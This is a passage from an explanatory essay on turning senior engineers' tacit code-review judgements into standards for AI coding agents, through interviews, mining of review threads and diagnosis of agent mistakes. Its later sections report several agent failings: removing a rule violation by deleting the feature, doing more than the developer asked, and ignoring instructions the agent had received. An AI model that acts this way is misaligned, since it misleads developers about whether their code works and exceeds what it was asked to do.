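4. The interviewer picks out the moments of decision and asks about each one. What information did she use, and where did it come from? How did the case compare with others she had seen? Did any written guidance apply, and did she trust it?
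5. The interviewer changes the facts. Would she have decided differently if the call had gone to the company's own server? What would a newcomer have done?

The second and third steps, and the choice of moments to examine, follow the older technique described in AHRQ's *Critical Incident Technique*. The questions in the fourth step are based on Hoffman's shortened version of the method, which is a good place to start because it comes with a script and forms to fill in. *A Knowledge Elicitation Techniques for Educational Development* reports that researchers have also used the method on programmers who are expert at debugging.

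Militello and colleagues developed the second method, applied cognitive task analysis, for the US Navy, whose course designers had no training in psychology and little time. The method consists of three interviews and a table. In the first interview, the expert breaks a task into three to six steps and marks those that take skilled judgement. For code review, the steps might be understanding the purpose of the change, finding what else it affects, looking for what could fail in production and judging whether it fits the codebase. The interviewer spends the remaining time on the marked steps.

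The second interview, called the knowledge audit, covers aspects of expertise identified by earlier research, such as noticing subtle cues, seeing the big picture, knowing tricks of the trade and spotting anomalies. For each aspect, the expert gives an example from experience, explains what she looked for and says why a novice would find it difficult. One firefighter said that when he and his partner search a burning building, they stop, hold their breath and listen, because novices mistake their own breathing for a victim's. The question about anomalies suits code review especially well because it covers noticing when something that should be there is missing, such as a timeout, even though nothing on the screen draws attention to it.

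In the third interview, the expert works through a prepared scenario and explains what she would do at each point, what she thinks is going on, which cues led her to think so, and what mistakes a novice would make. The researchers originally asked for her assessment before her actions, but reversed the order when they found that people first describe what they did and then explain why. A software team already has scenarios in its agent-written pull requests, and can show the same one to every senior engineer. Finally, the interviewer combines the answers in a table that lists each difficult judgement, why it is difficult, common errors, and the cues and strategies experts use.

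*Designing for implementation*, a study of hospital trauma care, used the critical decision method for unusual cases and applied cognitive task analysis for routine work. For code, the first method would suit incidents and surprising rejections, and the second would suit everyday review. Commoncog's *An Easier Method for Extracting Tacit Knowledge* describes the critical decision method as very hard to learn and slow to carry out, so most teams should probably begin with the scenario interview.

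The evidence that either method works better than an intelligent conversation is weaker than the methods' reputation suggests. In the evaluation by Militello and colleagues, all 23 students had a two-hour introduction, then 11 had six hours of training in the method while the others interviewed however they liked. About 93% of the items in the trained students' tables concerned thinking rather than facts or routine behaviour, and experts judged that at least 90% of the information was the kind that only experienced people would be likely to know. But the researchers found few differences between the two groups. The groups were small and the students varied widely in skill. The untrained students had also learned to fill in the final table, which may have shown them what to ask. A team with no time to learn a method can at least decide in advance what information an interview needs to collect.

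### The study with five senior engineers

Feng, Yun and Wang (2026) make the most direct use of applied cognitive task analysis with today's programmers in *From Junior to Senior*. They interviewed five senior engineers, all men aged 28 to 46 and based in the United States, for an hour each. The first 20 minutes covered how the engineers had acquired their tacit knowledge, how AI tools affected their work and how they mentored others. In the remaining 40, each engineer broke a familiar kind of task into steps and said which steps required the hardest judgement and which were the most dangerous to hand to AI. Two chose debugging and three chose building a feature.

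Most of the hard judgements were about the whole system, such as how it might fail, what depends on what, and which explanations of a fault to rule out. One engineer gave an example that is close to an unwritten standard. An AI tool had proposed a method for training models. The method ran correctly, but the company couldn't accept it because it was incompatible with the company's own versions of two tools. Other knowledge came out only as a feeling, as when one engineer said he could look at something and tell that it wasn't going to work very well.

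The researchers then anonymized and edited the tasks the engineers had described, and asked all five engineers to rate how well each one demonstrated tacit knowledge. For the highest-rated task, they built a web application with three bugs that produced no error messages. Ten junior engineers had half an hour to repair it with Cursor, a coding agent, and five of them fixed all three bugs.

Feng and colleagues showed that the method fits into an hour with working engineers and produces material specific enough to build a test from. But they were looking for a debugging exercise rather than code standards, and they didn't compare the method with an ordinary interview. Five people also can't tell us much about senior engineers in general. If only 55% of senior engineers held some view, five chosen at random would all hold it about one time in twenty, so a large minority could disagree with a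 view that all five shared. These five weren't chosen at random either, since the researchers found them through LinkedIn and personal referrals. A team drawing up its own standards is in a better position, because if it has five senior engineers, it can interview everyone whose opinion it needs.

### From a rejected change to a usable standard

Suppose an interviewer at the online shop uses the critical decision method with the engineer who rejected the exchange-rate function that returned 1 whenever a lookup failed. She recalls opening the change, reading to the end of the function and rejecting it. When the interviewer asks what she noticed, she points to the line that catches every error. Then she hesitates, because plenty of the team's code does that and she usually approves it with a comment.

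The interviewer now shows her some variations. She would reject the function if it caught only network errors and still returned 1. She would accept a different function that showed a grey box when a product photo failed to load. She would grumble but merge the exchange-rate function if it caught every error but then displayed "price unavailable". Of the three rules that could have explained the rejection, only the ban on guessed exchange rates fits all her verdicts, so her first explanation was wrong.

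That rule still needs limits. When the interviewer asks about using yesterday's exchange rate, the engineer says it depends. After more questions, she explains that a day-old rate is fine while the customer is browsing product pages, but at checkout she wants one from the last ten minutes. The sales department's internal forecasts can use estimates, and prices already in the shop's own currency don't need a rate.

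Next comes severity. She would hold up a release to stop the shop from charging a guessed price, but a rate that was 30 hours old on a product page could wait until next week. When the interviewer asks why she feels so strongly, she remembers that a similar shortcut once sold a batch of 80-euro headphones for 80 yen each. The interviewer writes this up:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Standard | Calculate customers' prices only from a rate that the provider supplied in the last ten minutes. If there isn't one, show "price unavailable" and don't take the order. |
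| Scope | All code that shows prices to customers or charges them. Internal forecasts are outside it. |
| Exceptions | Product pages may use a stored rate up to 24 hours old. Prices in the shop's own currency need no rate. |
| Severity | A guessed rate, or an old one at checkout, blocks the merge. An old rate on a product page needs fixing within a week. |
| Reason | A wrong rate can sell goods at a small fraction of their price. |
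| Rejected example | The function that returns 1 after a failed lookup |
| Accepted example | A function that catches the error and displays "price unavailable" |

The reason behind a standard helps when someone meets a case that the wording doesn't settle, such as a refund in another currency. Garg has a format for turning such records into instructions, but they are useful in any format.

The interviewer should read the record back to the engineer, since people often notice a wrong word more easily than they can supply the right one. A harder test is to have the engineer and a colleague who wasn't at the interview separately judge the same six new pieces of code, with the colleague working from the record. If each verdict were a coin toss, the two would agree on all six only once in 64 tries. The set needs both code that should pass and code that should fail, or he could match her verdicts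 by rejecting everything. Searching the existing code for violations also helps. If the team has merged ten functions that break the new standard, the engineer may have described what she wants the team to do rather than what it enforces.

### When senior engineers disagree

Interviews on one of Garg's projects revealed that two senior engineers had different thresholds for calling a security concern "critical" rather than "important". Nobody had noticed, because the two reviewed different pull requests. A change could be blocked or approved depending on which of them reviewed it. The team had to make the distinction explicit when it wrote a shared instruction, though Garg doesn't say how it chose between the two thresholds.

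Experts in other fields disagree just as much. When Militello and colleagues asked two electronic warfare instructors to rate the importance of the students' revisions to a training manual, the two agreed on only 34% of them. The instructors taught different courses and had served on different types of ship, where the job could be very different, so neither was necessarily wrong. Engineers who look after different parts of a codebase can disagree for the same reason, and the remedy is then to narrow each standard's scope.

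A team will find more of these disagreements if people give their verdicts separately before they talk. Habitat Thinking prefers to interview the whole group together. That makes it easy to discuss a disagreement once someone raises it, but a junior member may not contradict a respected colleague. Feng and colleagues had engineers rate the tasks in a survey after the interviews, borrowing from the Delphi method, in which experts give their opinions independently and then see a summary of what the others think. A team could do something similar by having each senior engineer grade ten old pull requests alone, then meeting to discuss the ones they graded differently.

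Who should settle a disagreement between engineers depends on what it is about. If they disagree about whether a slow server can stall the page, they should test it. If they disagree about a name, it hardly matters who decides, so long as everyone then uses it. Setting a threshold for "critical" means deciding how much risk and delay the company will accept, so it should be up to whoever is responsible for the consequences. For security, that may be a head of security who never reviews code. The most senior engineer may know the code best but not have the authority to accept that risk.

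Averaging the two opinions is usually a mistake, since the result may be a rule that neither engineer would apply. Until somebody has decided, the team shouldn't let an agent or an automatic check block changes on the disputed point. Habitat Thinking suggests recording disagreements in architecture decision records, short files that state a decision, its context and its consequences. It estimates that writing a record takes about ten minutes when the decision is fresh, while reconstructing the decision six months later may take hours. The record should include the losing argument, because the same disagreement will come back when someone new joins.

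### Whether experts can say what they know

Some philosophers and computer scientists would expect these interviews to fail. Polanyi held that people rely on details they can't report, and the engineer in the invented session did name the wrong line at first. Of Collins's three kinds of tacit knowledge, interviews work best for relational knowledge, which experts haven't shared only because nobody has asked. Somatic knowledge, or bodily skill, hardly matters in judging code. Collective knowledge is difficult to capture because it belongs to the group and changes with it. An interview records what the group would accept this month. An engineer who stays in the group will notice when that changes, but someone still has to update the written record.

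The computer scientist Peter Naur raised a similar objection about programs themselves in his 1985 essay "Programming as Theory Building". He argued that the people who write a program build a theory of it, which lets them explain how it relates to the part of the world it deals with, why each part is as it is, and how best to change it. In his view, no documentation can fully convey that theory. One of his cases was a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run. A second team tried to extend it with full documentation and advice from the original team. Several of the second team's proposals ignored facilities already built into the design and would have ruined its simplicity with patches. The original team saw this immediately and found simple solutions within the existing structure. Feng and colleagues quote Naur's conclusion that a program dies when the team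 that possesses its theory breaks up. Shaw cites a recent report that Ford lost critical knowledge when it tried to replace people with AI and is now trying to hire senior engineers back.

An expert who can't state a general rule can often still justify her verdict on a particular case. An engineer who can't define a good abstraction, for example, can often explain why one abstraction is worse than another. An interviewer can then test her explanation by changing the case, as happened with the line that caught every error. Several established techniques for drawing out tacit knowledge start from cases. *The use of tacit and explicit knowledge in public health*, a qualitative study that lists such techniques as background, mentions ripple-down rules, in which an expert's correction of a case adds a rule to the system.

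This largely answers Polanyi's objection, provided the team checks the explanation on new cases. If it fits only the case it came from, the engineer may have made it up afterwards. The reply also suits language models better than it suited earlier software, which needed exact rules. *How to Build AI Agents by Augmenting LLMs with Codified Human Expert* (2026) describes interviews with experts whose knowledge was then built into an agent. Its developers turned the exact rules into Python scripts. Advice that depended on judgement, such as using dashed lines in a chart for variables that hadn't converged, couldn't be reduced to simple rules, so they had to give it to the model in its instructions or in text that it retrieved. A senior engineer can therefore pass on some judgements without turning them into exact rules, though only trials on new code will show whether an agent applies them as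 she would.

The reply is weaker against Naur's argument. His second group had the reasons for the compiler's design in writing and could question its authors, but they still didn't see which reasons applied to their problem. A collection of justified verdicts helps an agent most when the next change resembles one that somebody has already judged. If a task calls for a structure the team has never considered, there may be no comparable case, and it is better for a senior engineer to review the design before the agent writes the code.

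## Extracting standards from past code reviews and existing code

An interview captures what an engineer can recall in an hour. A team's records contain judgements engineers made while looking at the code, including those of people who have since left. The records can also correct what engineers say in interviews. If an engineer says she always insists on timeouts, her last fifty reviews will show whether she does.

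A review thread is a reviewer's comment on particular lines of a proposed change, plus any replies. It usually contains the offending code, the objection and, if the author complied, a version the reviewer accepted. A reverted change, which the team merged and later withdrew, points to a problem that both the tests and the reviewers missed. Incident reports describe requirements that nobody thought of until something failed in production, and the damage the failure caused. Design records list the options a team rejected and why, which nobody can recover from the finished code.

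Reviewers rarely comment on standards that everyone already meets, and an approval without comments doesn't show what the reviewer checked. Some of the reasoning happened outside the review, in chat or in person. A comment like "please use the helper" records a decision without a reason, and the team may have changed its mind since.

It helps to extract standards from several kinds of record. *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (Aggarwal and Ghalaty, 2026) describes rules that engineers at Microsoft compiled for agents working on a platform of more than 35 services. Of the first 18 rules, seven came from human reviewers, four from automated review tools, four from analysis by the engineers or agents, and three from production errors. A team that looked only at human reviewers' comments would have missed 11 of them.

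### How DesignHunter mines review threads

*Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?*, published in April 2026, introduced DesignHunter, a method that uses language models to turn review threads into design constraints. It works as follows:

1. A program divides the comments in each thread into consecutive windows of six, so a thread of 14 comments gives windows of six, six and two. Some discussions run to hundreds of comments, and models tend to overlook material in the middle of a long text.
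2. For each window, a model lists the problems people raised and drops procedural ones, such as requests to update the branch. It extracts each suggestion with its stated reason and checks that both come from the discussion. It can read the previous window, but only as background.
3. The program finds the lines of code that the thread is about and compares the first and final versions of the file. If those lines never changed, it counts the suggestion as not adopted. Otherwise, a model judges whether the old code went against the suggestion and the new code follows it. If so, the model also writes down when the suggestion applies.
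4. The program groups similar suggestions. Similarity of meaning makes up 80% of the score, and the description of the problem counts four times as much as the proposed solution. The other 20% depends mainly on whether the suggestions came from the same thread, review or pull request. Two reviewers who proposed opposite solutions to the same problem can therefore end up in the same group.
5. A model merges the suggestions in a group if they address the same problem and separates them if they don't. The result is a constraint that states the problem, the options for solving it and the conditions under which each option is suitable. Each option links back to the original comments and code. Suggestions that nobody adopted can still serve as evidence about alternatives.

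DesignHunter extracted 10,885 constraints from six open-source projects. Two experienced developers checked a random sample of 374 and found 90.4% of them valid, with a sampling error of about three percentage points either way. At that rate, roughly 1,000 of the full set are probably invalid. The developers' agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.74, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect.

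A project also might not enforce every valid constraint. The paper describes the two developers as domain experts, not as maintainers of the projects. In a later step, annotators judged whether constraints were specific enough to check and relevant to particular tasks, and kept 1,787 of 2,458 constraint-task pairs. The benchmark uses these pairs, and agents' patches met every applicable constraint about half the time at best.

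The adoption check in the third step is useful because it separates suggestions that changed the code from those that didn't. But it can miss an adopted suggestion if the author made the fix in another file. It can also count one reviewer's taste as adopted, since authors often give in to get their changes merged. And because the check covers only changes within the pull request, it doesn't show whether the team later regretted adopting a suggestion.

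### The duplicate rows in Django

Django, a web framework and one of the six projects, provides a good example of such regret. Django websites often have forms that offer choices from a database, such as the people who could edit an article. Wesseling, in *limit_choices_to on a ForeignKey can render duplicate options in formfield*, reported that some lists showed the same choice more than once. This happened when the filter behind the list combined several tables, because someone who matched in two ways, such as by belonging to two eligible groups, produced two rows. Django's developers merged a simple fix that passed all the tests. It called `distinct()`, which tells the database to discard repeated rows.

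To find repeated rows, a database has to compare the values in every requested column. The user urandom soon reported, in *Distinct queries will cause errors with some custom model fields*, that queries failed if a table contained a column type the database couldn't compare, such as PostgreSQL's "point" type. A developer found that Oracle had a similar problem with long text. Django 1.3 was about to come out, so a maintainer reverted the fix "until a more satisfying solution can be found".

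Wesseling then wrote a patch that removed the duplicates in Python. It had to do this twice, once to display the list and once to look up the user's choice, because choosing a duplicated entry caused an error. A maintainer disliked the patch and asked why no test reproduced the failure that had led to the revert. Wesseling replied that it was hard to test.

The problem remained open for nearly ten years. Reviewers of a new pull request then compared `distinct()`, removing duplicates in Python, and `Exists()`. They chose `Exists()`, which checks whether each person has at least one match, so each person appears only once and the database doesn't have to compare the troublesome columns.

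Even this decision had limits. Achtemichuk (2021), in *MySQL performance regression in forms.models.apply_limit_choices_to_to_formfield*, reported that the new query took about 25 seconds on MySQL 5.7 with 3.4 million users. A maintainer couldn't reproduce the delay on MySQL 8, and Achtemichuk went back to the older Django function on his own site. In DesignHunter's format, the whole history might look like this:

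| Options for avoiding duplicate choices | When the option is suitable | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| `distinct()` | The database can compare every column in the query | Merged, then reverted after errors on PostgreSQL and Oracle |
| Remove duplicates in Python | The code does it both when displaying the list and when looking up the choice | Proposed, never merged |
| `Exists()` | The default, but check its speed on MySQL 5.7 | Merged in Django 3.2 |

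No single record contains all of this. The objection to `distinct()` is in a different ticket from the original problem, and the complaint about MySQL is in a third. If someone had mined the project between the first fix and the revert, `distinct()` would have looked like approved practice. In the DesignHunter study, an agent given the original problem also used `distinct()` and passed every test in the benchmark.

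### Inferring rules from code alone

Many codebases have few useful review comments, but the code contains evidence of what programmers thought they had to do. *Bugs as Deviant Behavior* (Engler, Chen and colleagues, 2001) used such evidence to find bugs in Linux and OpenBSD without first learning either system's rules.

"Bugs as Deviant Behavior" distinguishes between beliefs that a programmer must hold and those she may hold. In one Linux driver, the code checked whether a pointer was null (pointed to nothing) and, if it was, tried to read data through it. The check implies that the pointer is null at that moment, and the read implies that it isn't. One of these beliefs has to be wrong, and a program can detect the contradiction without knowing which.

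Beliefs that a programmer may hold require counting. Engler and colleagues started from templates such as "*a* must be paired with *b*" and searched the code for operations that fit. If programmers follow one operation with another 999 times out of 1,000, the pairing is probably a rule and the exception is probably a bug. To compare candidate rules, they used the statistic

z = (e/n − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

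where n is the number of places in which a rule could apply, e is the number in which the code follows it, and p₀ is the rate expected in advance, usually 0.9. A rule that the code follows in 99 of 100 places scores 3.0, and one that it follows in 999 of 1,000 scores 10.4. Following a rule in three places out of four scores −1.0. Engler and colleagues first tried accepting every rule above a fixed score, but the results depended too much on where they set it. They did better by ranking the suspected bugs and reading down the list until there were too many false alarms. Their checkers found hundreds of bugs, many of which led to corrections in Linux.

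Counting also works for style. *Learning Natural Coding Conventions* (Allamanis, Barr and colleagues, 2014) reported that a third of code reviews contained feedback about conventions. The researchers built NATURALIZE, which learns a project's naming and formatting habits from its code and suggests changes that fit. Its top naming suggestions were 94% accurate. They also used it to prepare 18 patches for five open-source projects, which accepted 14. The acceptances are better evidence that the projects wanted the conventions than the accuracy figure is, because someone on the project had to agree to each change.

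### Common practice and approved practice

Engler and colleagues assumed that programmers are usually right. This is nearly true by definition for house conventions, and it is reasonable for rules whose violation soon causes trouble, because programmers will have fixed most of the violations. The assumption is much weaker for reliability, where bad code can work for years before anything goes wrong.

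Suppose the online shop's code makes 100 calls to other servers and only five have timeouts. The rule "every call has a timeout" scores −28.3. Engler and colleagues recommend also scoring the opposite of each rule, and "no call has a timeout" scores 1.7. A program that relied on these scores would report the five calls with timeouts as the likely mistakes. The senior engineer who rejects every missing timeout would disagree, but the scores don't take her opinion into account.

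The Django case shows the same gap. After the revert, a maintainer pointed out that Django still used `distinct()` in other places, where it might cause the same errors. Another ticket, *Admin searches should use distinct, if query involves joins*, even asked for more of it. Someone who counted calls to `distinct()` would have found plenty of support for using it. Reviewers' approval isn't conclusive either, since the DesignHunter study found that some accepted patches broke the projects' own design constraints.

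Agents can make this worse because they imitate the code around them, as they did almost every time in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues. Both available implementations were sound, so the experiment didn't measure how readily agents copy bad code, but the copying didn't depend on quality. If agents add another 100 calls without timeouts to the shop's code, the score for "no call has a timeout" rises from 1.7 to 3.5, even though no engineer has made a decision about timeouts.

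A team can reduce the problem by giving more weight to code it trusts, as Engler and colleagues suggest. It could also leave out code that agents wrote and nobody reviewed closely. But counting only identifies common practices, and somebody has to decide which of them the team wants as rules.

### Tools that turn review comments into rules

Several companies now sell or use tools that extract rules from code reviews. The most detailed measurements come from GA technologies, a Japanese property company. *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (Asada, Nakasaka and colleagues, 2026) tracks the rules that GA technologies' review system, Kleene, extracted from the company's review threads.

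To avoid extracting platitudes, Kleene hides the human reviewer's comment and gives a model up to three attempts to review the same change. If the model makes the same point, a rule would add little, so the system is designed to discard the comment thread. In 627 of 974 recorded tests, the model never made the reviewer's point. The comments it missed are the most likely to contain information that a general-purpose model lacks.

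Over 65 days of use, 464 of the extracted rules had at least one chance to apply. Kleene cited 259 of them in draft comments. It withheld many of these drafts, leaving 195 rules with at least one remaining comment. The records show a resulting change to the code for 94 rules, about a fifth of the 464. The other rules may still be useful, since the right situation may never have arisen or the model may not have opened the rule. The records don't show which.

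The rules also contained a good deal that the reviewers hadn't written. Asada and colleagues examined 12 rules and found 56 clauses that later comments gave as reasons. Only two were explicit in the original threads. Another 38 added conditions or steps to something a reviewer had written, and the other 16 had no source they could find. In one thread, a reviewer had asked for limits on the number of items in a list. The model that extracted the rule added a reason the reviewer hadn't given, that without a limit, the number of queries and calls to outside services would grow with the list. Two months later, Kleene cited this reason in a sensible objection to code that sent a notification for every record in a loop.

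To test whether the rewriting helped, the researchers prepared ten code changes with problems that a reviewer should report. A model found three problems without help, eight when it had the original review thread and ten when it had the extracted rule. The cases came from only five rules, and the difference between eight and ten could easily be chance. A team with a few good threads might do almost as well by giving them to its agents directly, if it can find the right thread for each task.

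Aggarwal and Ghalaty report that after their team wrote rules against nine kinds of mistake, none recurred in 74 "session-exposures". But they counted an exposure for each kind of mistake in every later session, whatever the session was for. All 74 came from 11 recorded sessions, only four of which were mainly for writing code, so the agents may have had few opportunities to repeat the mistakes. There was also no comparison group without the rules.

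Commercial tools differ mainly in what they use as evidence and how rules are approved. Qodo's *Rule Miner* considers only comments that led to code changes, and draws on about 1,000 of a repository's most recently merged pull requests. It usually requires a pattern to recur, unless the comment came from a reviewer with strong ownership of the code. For organisations that joined since September 2026, new rules take effect automatically by default, while earlier customers approve them first. Kodus' *Kody Rules Generation* uses three months of reviews and requires someone to import each rule by hand.

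Bugbot, Cursor's code review tool, learns rules from developers' reactions and replies to its comments, and from problems that it missed but human reviewers caught. It tests candidate rules on new pull requests before activating them. Zhao reports in *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules* that more than 110,000 repositories had turned the feature on and produced more than 44,000 rules, which suggests that most had none. Zhao also reports that developers now fix 78% of the bugs Bugbot finds before merging, up from 52%, but credits the improvement to experiments Cursor ran before introducing learned rules, so it doesn't show whether the rules work.

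### Checking a mined rule before it takes effect

Mining produces rules much faster than people can check them. At five minutes each, checking DesignHunter's 10,885 constraints would take about 900 hours. There is also no reliable way to pick out the useful rules automatically. When Asada and colleagues ranked rules by features such as length and whether they contained an example, the top half included 53.8% of the rules that later produced a comment Kleene didn't withhold, compared with 49.2% expected by chance. A team should probably start by checking the rules whose violation would do the most harm.

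Suppose that a reviewer at the online shop once wrote "this needs a ten-second timeout" next to the exchange-rate call. From this, a tool proposes the rule "Every network call must give up after ten seconds and retry three times." Before an agent receives the rule, someone should do the following:

1. **Compare it with the original thread.** The reviewer didn't mention retries or any other call. Retrying a payment could charge a customer twice, so an engineer has to approve that part separately or delete it.
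2. **Find out what happened later.** The team may have reverted the change, had an incident because of it or settled the question differently in another thread, as Django's developers did.
3. **Search the existing code for violations.** *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) identified 51 architectural rules in agents' instruction files that the code already broke when somebody wrote them. If 95 of the shop's 100 calls have no timeout, the team needs to decide whether to repair them or apply the rule only to new code. Otherwise, the agent will have one instruction and 95 examples that contradict it.
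4. **Try it on code that should pass.** Kleene's developers tested whether each rule produced a comment when it should, but not whether the reviewer stayed silent when it should. The shop's rule should not produce a complaint about a program that listens for messages over a permanently open connection.
5. **Look for conflicts with other rules.** One of the Microsoft team's rules told agents to dispose of every resource of a certain type after use. Another told them never to dispose of network clients that came from a shared factory, although these were resources of that type. The team noticed the contradiction during a code review and narrowed the first rule.
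6. **Ask a second engineer whether the team would enforce it.** One persistent reviewer can leave forty comments about the same personal dislike, and a tool that looks for recurring comments may take this for a team standard. The second engineer should be someone who didn't write any of them.

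## Finding out what a particular mistake shows

Suppose the online shop has adopted its timeout rule, and an agent then submits a call to a delivery company's tracking server without a timeout. The obvious response is to write the rule down again, more firmly. That will help only if the agent lacked the rule. The same missing timeout can have at least six causes, and most of them call for something else:

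| Cause | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers disagree about the requirement | Two engineers who judge the change separately reach different verdicts | Settle the question before telling the agent anything |
| Nobody wrote the requirement down | A search finds no statement of it, and the mistake becomes rare once someone adds one | Record the requirement with the case that revealed it |
| The written requirement never reached the agent | The text exists, but the log of the agent's session doesn't contain it | Move the text, or link to it from a file the agent always reads |
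| The agent could have inferred the requirement from the code | Nearby code follows it consistently, or most other models meet it without instructions | Point the agent to a good example, or gather scattered code in one place |
| The agent had the requirement and didn't follow it | The log contains the text, and the agent repairs the code correctly once someone points out the violation | Add an automatic check, or remove competing instructions |
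| The task was beyond the agent | The agent tries to comply and fails, even after someone points out the violation | Use smaller steps or a stronger model, or have an engineer do the hard part |

These causes can combine. If a rule is missing from the instruction file and is also too hard for the agent to apply, writing it down will prevent only some of the mistakes.

### Checking the causes in order

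The table lists the causes in the order a team should check them, since the early checks take minutes and can make the later ones unnecessary. The team should first show the change to a second engineer without telling her why the first one rejected it. If she would have merged it, the team had no settled requirement for the agent to miss.

Reviewers are especially likely to disagree when an agent has only partly met a requirement. In *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents*, two engineers separately judged whether a migrated system still enforced each of 160 business rules. They disagreed about 11, most of which the agent had carried over incompletely. For one of these, the agent had written a check for duplicate device numbers, but the new program never ran it when someone added or changed a device.

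If both engineers reject the change, someone should search for a written version of the requirement, including places where agents don't normally look. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), a study of how agents repair violations of project rules, notes that such rules often appear only in contributor guides, or nowhere. If they find one, the session log should show whether the text entered the agent's context window. The team shouldn't guess this from the code, because an agent that never saw the timeout rule and one that disregarded it may write the same call.

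If the search finds nothing, the team probably needs to write the requirement down. Castle and Rubeck recommend storing it in the repository with the rejected case, since a rule stated only in conversation can't prevent the same mistake from recurring. A test of the program's output may not be enough, because two programs can produce the same output in different ways, only one of which the team accepts. The shop's price page might pass a test because it fetched the current exchange rate, or because it used a guessed rate of 1 that happened to match the test data.

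A requirement that nobody wrote down may still be visible in the code. If all the shop's other calls go through a helper that sets a timeout, a team can reasonably expect the agent to use it. Yao and colleagues used a rule for such cases when they audited benchmarks, and a team could borrow it. They compared how several models handled the same task, and blamed the task description if more than half of the models usually omitted something it didn't state. Otherwise, they assumed that a reader could have inferred the requirement, and blamed the programs that omitted it.

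By this rule, 29 of the 113 tasks in the DeepSWE benchmark had inadequate descriptions. One task was to add a flag showing whether a text window was following the newest entries, but the description didn't specify the flag's value when automatic scrolling was turned off. The reference solution set it to false in that case, while all 30 programs that Yao and colleagues audited set it to true. One more sentence in the description would have removed the ambiguity.

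A team that adopts the rule should treat the result as provisional. As Yao and colleagues point out, models may recognise a requirement and still omit it, since training that rewards passing tests doesn't reward anything the tests don't check, and harnesses often include instructions to keep changes small. Several models may also misread a clear description in the same way.

An agent can also have all the relevant code and overlook part of it. In *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents*, the agent failed to reproduce 100 of the old system's 331 rules and database operations. The engineer who sorted these failures attributed six to incorrect implementation and 94 to omissions, which ranged from a single validation rule to an entire neighbouring module, although the researchers had supplied the code. Layout seems to have mattered more than size. The agent reproduced between 92% and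 95% of the business rules in three of the four medium-sized features, where the rules were concentrated in a few well-organised classes. In the small features it reproduced 83% on average, because some of the rules were in the code for on-screen forms. A team that finds a requirement scattered like this can reorganise the code or state the requirement in words.

If the log shows that the agent had the requirement, the team needs to know whether it could have complied. The simplest way to find out is to point to the offending line and ask the agent to fix it. If it promptly adds a working timeout, it could have done so from the start, and a check that reports violations will probably help more than another sentence of instructions. If it adds a limit that doesn't work, or breaks something else, it may not be capable of the task.

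Someone should also check that the repaired program still works as intended. An agent can remove a violation by deleting the feature that contains it, and *Fixed or Deleted?* set out to measure how often this happens. The study also found that agents working alone usually edited the defect-free changes they reviewed, so an agent's willingness to change its code is poor evidence that the code was wrong.

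An agent that can complete a task may fail when the code also has to fit a particular architecture. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* cites a controlled study in which adding structural constraints, such as required layers, lowered the share of tests that agents passed by an average of 27 percentage points. When doing both at once is too hard, the agent may do better if it builds the structure first and then adds the feature.

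### Rerunning the task with and without the rule

To find out whether a missing rule caused the mistake, the team can restore the repository to the state the agent found it in and run the task again, say ten times with the rule and ten times without. Everything else, including the model and the harness, should stay the same. Each run should start afresh rather than revise the rejected code, and the engineer who judges the results shouldn't know which runs included the rule.

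Suppose that the agent omits the timeout in seven of the ten runs without the rule and in one of the ten with it. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if the rule makes no difference. In that case, the eight violations could fall in any eight of the 20 runs, which makes 125,970 equally likely arrangements. In 1,200 of them, exactly seven violations fall in the runs without the rule, and in another 45, all eight do. The same number of arrangements are equally uneven in the opposite direction, so the probability is

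p = 2 × (1,200 + 45) / 125,970 ≈ 0.02

Such a result suggests the agent lacked the requirement. If the agent omits the timeout seven times without the rule and six times with it, it probably has the rule but doesn't apply it, because it either pays the rule too little attention or can't comply.

| Violations in ten runs without the rule | Violations in ten runs with the rule | p | Likely interpretation |
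|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 0.02 | The agent lacked the requirement |
| 7 | 4 | 0.37 | Unclear without more runs |
| 7 | 6 | 1.00 | The agent doesn't apply the rule |

Rules that agents don't apply are common enough to make the last interpretation plausible. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) examined 2,053 written instructions and found that agents followed 54.4% of them in every commit to which they applied, and 37.3% in none. (An instruction that applied to only one commit was bound to fall into one of these groups.)

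Ten runs with the rule and ten without will reliably detect only very large effects. A valuable rule that lowered the true rate of violations from 70% to 30% would give a p below 0.05 in only about a quarter of experiments this size. Effects on rare mistakes are even harder to detect. If an agent omits the timeout one time in ten, there is a 35% chance that it will include it in all ten runs. It therefore makes sense to do the runs without the rule first and to stop if the mistake doesn't recur. The team will then know that the mistake is uncommon, but not why it happened.

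The rerun test can't show whether nobody wrote the requirement down, it never reached the agent, or the agent could have inferred it from the code. Giving the agent the rule should help in all three cases, so the team still needs the search, the session log and a look at the surrounding code.

The test is fairly cheap to run. Sessions in *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents* took about five minutes and cost $4.19 on average, so 20 similar runs would cost about $84. An engineer's time to judge the results would probably cost more. Few teams would run the test over a name that begins with "get", but it is worth the expense to find out why an agent keeps writing calls that can stall the shop.

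### The causes of mistakes in 20,574 sessions

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the largest attempt to measure how often different causes of agents' mistakes occur. It uses 20,574 sessions between developers and coding agents, collected from 1,639 public repositories and dating from September 2024 to April 2026. The researchers looked for what they call misalignment, where the agent departed from what the developer had asked for or intended, and the developer corrected it or objected.

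A language model, GPT-5.4, read each session and extracted possible episodes, with quotations as evidence. In a second pass, it discarded those that the quotations didn't support, which left 16,118 of the original 29,896. Two experts checked 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93% to be genuine. GPT-5.4 then gave each episode one cause, or occasionally two:

| Cause | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
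| The agent didn't follow an instruction that it had clearly received | 36.49% |
| The log doesn't reveal the cause | 26.85% |
| The instruction was ambiguous, incomplete or inconsistent | 15.36% |
| The agent acted before it knew enough about the project | 11.11% |
| The agent did more than the developer had asked | 9.47% |
| The agent lost track of something from earlier in the conversation | 4.30% |
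| The agent followed its usual practice instead of a stated preference | 2.44% |

The cause labels are not very reliable. Two researchers labelled the same 100 episodes and chose identical causes for 65%. After they settled their differences, GPT-5.4's labels matched the agreed ones 72% of the time, with a margin of error of eight or nine points. The largest category is also partly a catch-all, because annotators were to use it when an agent disobeyed a clear instruction and nothing more specific, such as lost context, explained why.

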